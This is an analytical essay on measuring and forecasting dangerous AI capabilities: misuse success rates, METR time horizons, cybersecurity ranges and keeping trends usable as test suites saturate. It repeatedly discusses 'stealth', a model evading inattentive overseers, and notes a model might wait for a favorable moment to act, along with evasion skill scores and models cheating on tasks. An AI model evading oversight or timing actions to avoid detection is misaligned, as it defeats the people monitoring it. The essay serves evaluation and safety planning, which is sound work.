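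Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a success probability, p, of 0.1%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln(p) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 5%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 13%.

In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were within that range, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, since with a forecast of 2% the true value could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Such a forecast is still far more informative than a test in which the behavior never appears.

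For stealth, the prompts could be different work situations, some with much less attentive overseers than others. The forecast would estimate how dangerous the worst situation in a large deployment might be, but it would not predict what the next model could do. It also relies on the tested situations being typical of real use, which may not hold if a model can choose when to act, because it might wait for an unusually favorable situation.

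This method also takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a specific short answer directly, which isn't possible for a long task with many ways to succeed. A stealth test with 1,000 situations and 100 attempts at each would need 100,000 runs. If every run failed, the ten highest estimates would all be zero and there would be no line to fit.

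## Keeping a usable trend as models improve

A rising score is a useful warning only if the developer sees several increases before a model reaches the danger level and still has time to act. That depends on how fast ability grows, how often the developer tests a new model, and how widely the tasks vary in difficulty.

### How much notice a rising score gives

In the logistic model from item response theory, the solve rate of a task with a discrimination of 1 rises from 10% to 90% as ability increases by 4.4 units. If ability grows by half a unit a month, that rise takes about nine months, and a developer that tests a new model every four months will get two or three readings within it. At one unit a month, the rise takes just over four months and the developer gets about one reading, which can't show a trend.

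Spreading out the tasks' difficulties makes the average score rise over a longer period, because it starts to rise when models become able to solve the easiest tasks and keeps rising until they can solve the hardest. The table compares three suites of eleven tasks, with a new model every four months.

| Difficulties of the eleven tasks | Gain in ability that takes the average score from 10% to 90% | At half a unit a month | At one unit a month |
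|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4.4 units | 9 months, 2 or 3 readings | 4 months, usually 1 reading |
| Spread evenly from −2 to 4 | 6.7 units | 13 months, 3 or 4 readings | 7 months, 1 or 2 readings |
| Spread evenly from −2 to 8 | 9.6 units | 19 months, 4 or 5 readings | 10 months, 2 or 3 readings |

On a steep task with a discrimination of 3, the solve rate rises from 10% to 90% over only 1.5 units of ability, which takes three months if models improve by half a unit a month. The whole rise can then happen between two releases, as may have happened with Google's Max Tokens task.

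Part of the climb may come after the danger level, so the climb may be longer than the notice it gives. Notice begins when the tester can tell that the score has risen. After no successes in 50 attempts, that takes about six successes in the next 50. A model averages six when its solve rate is 12%, which happens when its ability is two units below the task's difficulty. The next table assumes a danger level of 4.

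| Task difficulty | Ability at which the rise becomes clear | Notice at half a unit a month | Notice at one unit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 6 months | 0 to 3 months |
| 0 | −2 | 8 to 12 months | 2 to 6 months |

The shorter times apply when ability passes the detectable level just after a test, so the developer doesn't find out for another four months. The easier task gives much earlier notice, but on its own it only shows that ability is growing. The suite also needs tasks at 1, 2 and 3 so the tester can follow the growth toward the danger level.

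Developers can shorten the wait by testing models before release. Google DeepMind's framework allows developers to run lighter early-warning evaluations on later versions of a model, to confirm that those versions remain below a threshold. Testing also uses up some of the warning time. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that each of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, because runs fail, tasks need repair and people have to check for cheating.

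### How fast ability has been growing

Scores in the middle of the range allow a rough estimate of how fast models are improving. If p is the solve rate, ln(p/(1 − p)) measures how far the model's ability is above or below the task's difficulty. The rate of improvement is the change in this value divided by the number of months elapsed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains suitable figures. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, a gain of about 1.05 log-odds units. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British government's technology department (DSIT), provides a longer series on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks.

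| Tasks | Change in success | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity, 2023 to 2025 | Under 9% to about 50% | 0.10 units a month |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours, March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 0.15 units a month |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4 to 8 hours, March to October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 0.18 units a month |

METR's newest figures suggest that models are improving slightly faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If each unit of difficulty multiplies the time a human needs by 2.26, as Liu and colleagues found, a doubling equals 0.85 units, and models improve by about 0.24 units a month.

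All these speeds probably underestimate the speed on a single task, because averaging over tasks of different difficulty flattens the curve. Half a unit a month is therefore a cautious but reasonable planning assumption. Google has published too few stealth results for the same calculation, so stealth could be growing faster or slower.

The speed can also change. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports on a METR study of Anthropic that used the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. According to the study, capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If stealth sped up by the same factor, a nine-month climb would take three to seven months.

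### Two cybersecurity tests that skipped the middle

An average speed is a poor guide to the size of the step between one model and the next, or between one test suite and its replacement. Cybersecurity testing has produced an example of each.

#### Google's two sets of challenges

When Google moved from single-skill challenges to complete attacks, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 11 of 12 to 0 of 13, with no intermediate score.

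The older set has 50 challenges, including the 12 hard ones, and covers four skills that attackers need. One of these skills, staying hidden during and after an attack, overlaps with stealth. Google DeepMind had already retired its other cybersecurity tests, which added little to the results from this set.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a challenge counts as solved after a single success. A model might therefore "solve" a single-skill challenge with a success rate of only 2%. If a complete attack needed four such steps in a row, the model would succeed about once in six million attempts. A model that solves 11 out of 12 single-skill challenges could thus be very far from completing an attack, or quite close. Success rates for each stage would help tell these cases apart, but Google published only the end-to-end count and called it preliminary. Two-stage challenges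 would also have helped fill the gap between single skills and complete attacks.

#### The UK institute's hardest network

By contrast, results on one UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test jumped from the floor to the ceiling. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with strong security and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it. GPT-6 Astra beat it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

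AISI disclosed a setup error that makes the result less impressive. The models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if someone had already broken into the network, though they still had no login credentials. If Sol had the same advantage, the comparison between the models still holds, but nobody knows how either Astra model would have done from the intended starting point. AISI plans to test future models from one position outside the network and one inside, which would also replace a single all-or-nothing test with two tests of different difficulty.

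Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team watching it. The result therefore provides little evidence about stealth against attentive defenders.

The size of the jump is also unclear. Eleven successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true solve rate as low as 76%. If Sol had 12 attempts, its true solve rate could have been as high as 22%. On the logistic scale, those two limits are about 2.4 units apart, which is less than five months of progress at half a unit a month. The real gap could also be much larger, and a test with one outcome can't show whether the step was moderate or enormous.

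The two Astra models still differed in time and cost after their scores reached 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Recording time and cost is an easy way to get some information from a saturated test.

#### Tests that did register the middle

AISI's earlier networks gave more gradual results. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a harder simulation, which no earlier model had passed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance, but these scores could still have risen or fallen.

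AISI also has 95 narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert level, four models scored 48.6%, 52.4%, 68.6% and 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The scores are spread out and leave room for better models to score higher.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several skills. Success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion, the skill closest to stealth. A flat score in the middle of the range is much better evidence of a plateau than two scores of zero would be, and it suggests that stealth may not improve in step with other attack skills.

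### METR's time horizons

METR has maintained one trend since March 2025 by repeatedly adding harder tasks to its suite. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimates the time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's results, using the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty.

As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark had questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR combined three, with tasks ranging from single steps that take people a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. It connected them by how long the tasks take people, since they had nothing else in common.

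The mix of tasks makes the overall score rise gradually as models improve, even though success on many individual tasks rises steeply. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First version, with 170 tasks | Horizons double about every seven months from 2019 |
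| January 2026 | 228 tasks, with more long ones | Doubling time since 2023 falls from 165 to 131 days |
| February 2026 | METR tests Claude Opus 4.6 | Estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours |
| March 2026 | METR corrects an error in its statistical model | Recent estimates fall by up to 20% |
| May 2026 | METR adds an early version of Mythos Preview | METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable |
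| November 2026 | Much longer and more open-ended tasks | Horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months |

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little basis for setting the upper limit of the model's interval. The apparent acceleration at the time could have been real or a statistical artifact.

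#### Measurement limits

Near the top of a suite, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March post about its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow, which pushed its halfway point toward longer tasks. Among the methods METR compared, giving every model the same slope best predicted unseen results, which is a further reason to use the Rasch model for small suites.

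The choice of tasks mattered as much. Without the publicly available ones, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

Errors in human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed people were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by about four months. This matters for early warning because the developer needs to know when a model will reach a particular level as well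 as how fast it is improving.

Equal steps in human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A test builder who spaced tasks evenly by human time could end up with several of nearly the same difficulty.

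The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. People will still have to design replacement suites, at least for now.

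Using a measure with no maximum is one way to avoid running out of hard tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. On a project to speed up language model training, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Such a measure can still have a floor, since two of the older models made no real progress.

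### Replacing a suite before it saturates

#### When to start

Harder tasks have to be ready before the current ones saturate. AISI spent five months building its network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the latest test result may also be four months old, the builder has to start on harder tasks nine months before the solve rate on the current hardest task reaches 90%. The solve rate when that work has to start depends on how fast models are improving.

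| Growth in ability | Solve rate on the hardest task when work on the next suite should begin |
|---|---|
| A quarter of a unit a month | 49% |
| Half a unit a month | 9% |
| One unit a month | 0.1% |

If models improve by a quarter of a unit a month, the builder can wait for a clear rise in the success rate before starting the next suite. At half a unit a month, the builder should start after the first few successes in 50 attempts. At one unit a month, 50 attempts will usually produce no successes by the time work should begin, so the builder needs to start the next suite before using the current one.

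Evaluators can sometimes replace a test's tasks without changing its design. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, or some of the old ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the rebuilt test can again measure improvement.

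#### Linking the old and new suites

The tester should run the old and new suites on the same models. Suppose three models have abilities of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.8 on the old suite. The new suite has a different zero point and puts them at −1.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The differences are 2.1, 1.9 and 2.1, so adding about 2.0 to each new result places it on the old scale. If one of the differences were 0.5, the suites would probably be measuring partly different things, or one suite would be faulty.

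The method needs models that score between the floor and the ceiling on both suites. It can't use Gemini 3 Pro to link Google's two cybersecurity sets, because the model scored zero on the newer set, which gives only an upper limit on its ability there.

Shared tasks provide a second link. If a task has a difficulty of 3 on the old scale and 1 on the new one, the shift is again 2. In its January version, METR kept 102 of the original 170 tasks unchanged, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. Revised tasks should count as new ones. The shared tasks also need to stay private, or leaks will make newer models look better than they are.

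Each time new tests replace old ones, linking their scores adds some error. If each replacement has an independent standard error of 0.3 units, four replacements give a total standard error of 0.6 units, which is more than a month of progress if models improve by half a unit a month. Replacing only part of the suite at a time, with plenty of overlap, keeps each error small.

Combining old results with new ones without rerunning the older models can hide a change in the trend. When METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models and used estimates from its new task suite for the rest, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. But for models from 2023 onward, measured progress was about 20% faster on the new suite. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before, and the estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly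 different mix of difficulties.

#### Keeping the conditions constant

METR changed its testing software in the same update, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with the old software. Without this check, METR could have mistaken an effect of the software for an effect of the new tasks.

When elicitation improves, running a stealth suite with the same prompts, tools and budget for every model keeps the trend comparable but may underestimate the newest model. The tester should use this fixed setup for the trend and the best available setup for the safety decision. A tester who can run only one setup should choose the best one and rerun at least the previous model with it.

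Old models can be re-estimated only if they remain available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer public and others would have needed major changes to their tools. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its older models in working order.

For every score, the developer should record the versions of the model, tasks, grader and testing software, the number of attempts, the analysis method, and any change to the alert threshold. Google, for example, may raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. A later reader who sees only "below the alert threshold" could not tell whether the model hadn't improved or Google had raised the threshold.

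### Forecasting scores

Recent forecasts of test scores have often been too low. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat its hardest network, but two did. The institute had been revising its cybersecurity forecasts upward all year, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a forecaster who now works at METR, describes January predictions about software engineering that looked much too conservative a month later.

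Forecasts of real work may err in the other direction. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of research task that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. Both errors can occur at once, because a model can improve faster than expected on tidy, checkable tasks while still doing poorly on messy work. A forecast of a stealth score therefore predicts performance on the suite, and the developer needs separate evidence of how that performance carries over to real use.

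Random error alone can make a forecast useless. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 of 50 attempts and its successor, four months later, solves it in 20 of 50. Ability, measured in log-odds of success, appears to have grown by about 1 unit, and at that rate the solve rate will reach 90% in roughly 11 months. But the 95% interval for the growth runs from 0.1 to 1.9 units, so reaching 90% could take less than six months or about ten years.

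With ten independent tasks that show the same rise, the range narrows to between 8 and 15 months. Differences between tasks and changes in the speed of progress would widen it again. If the danger level lies near that 90% mark and new safeguards take eight months to build, the developer should start immediately.
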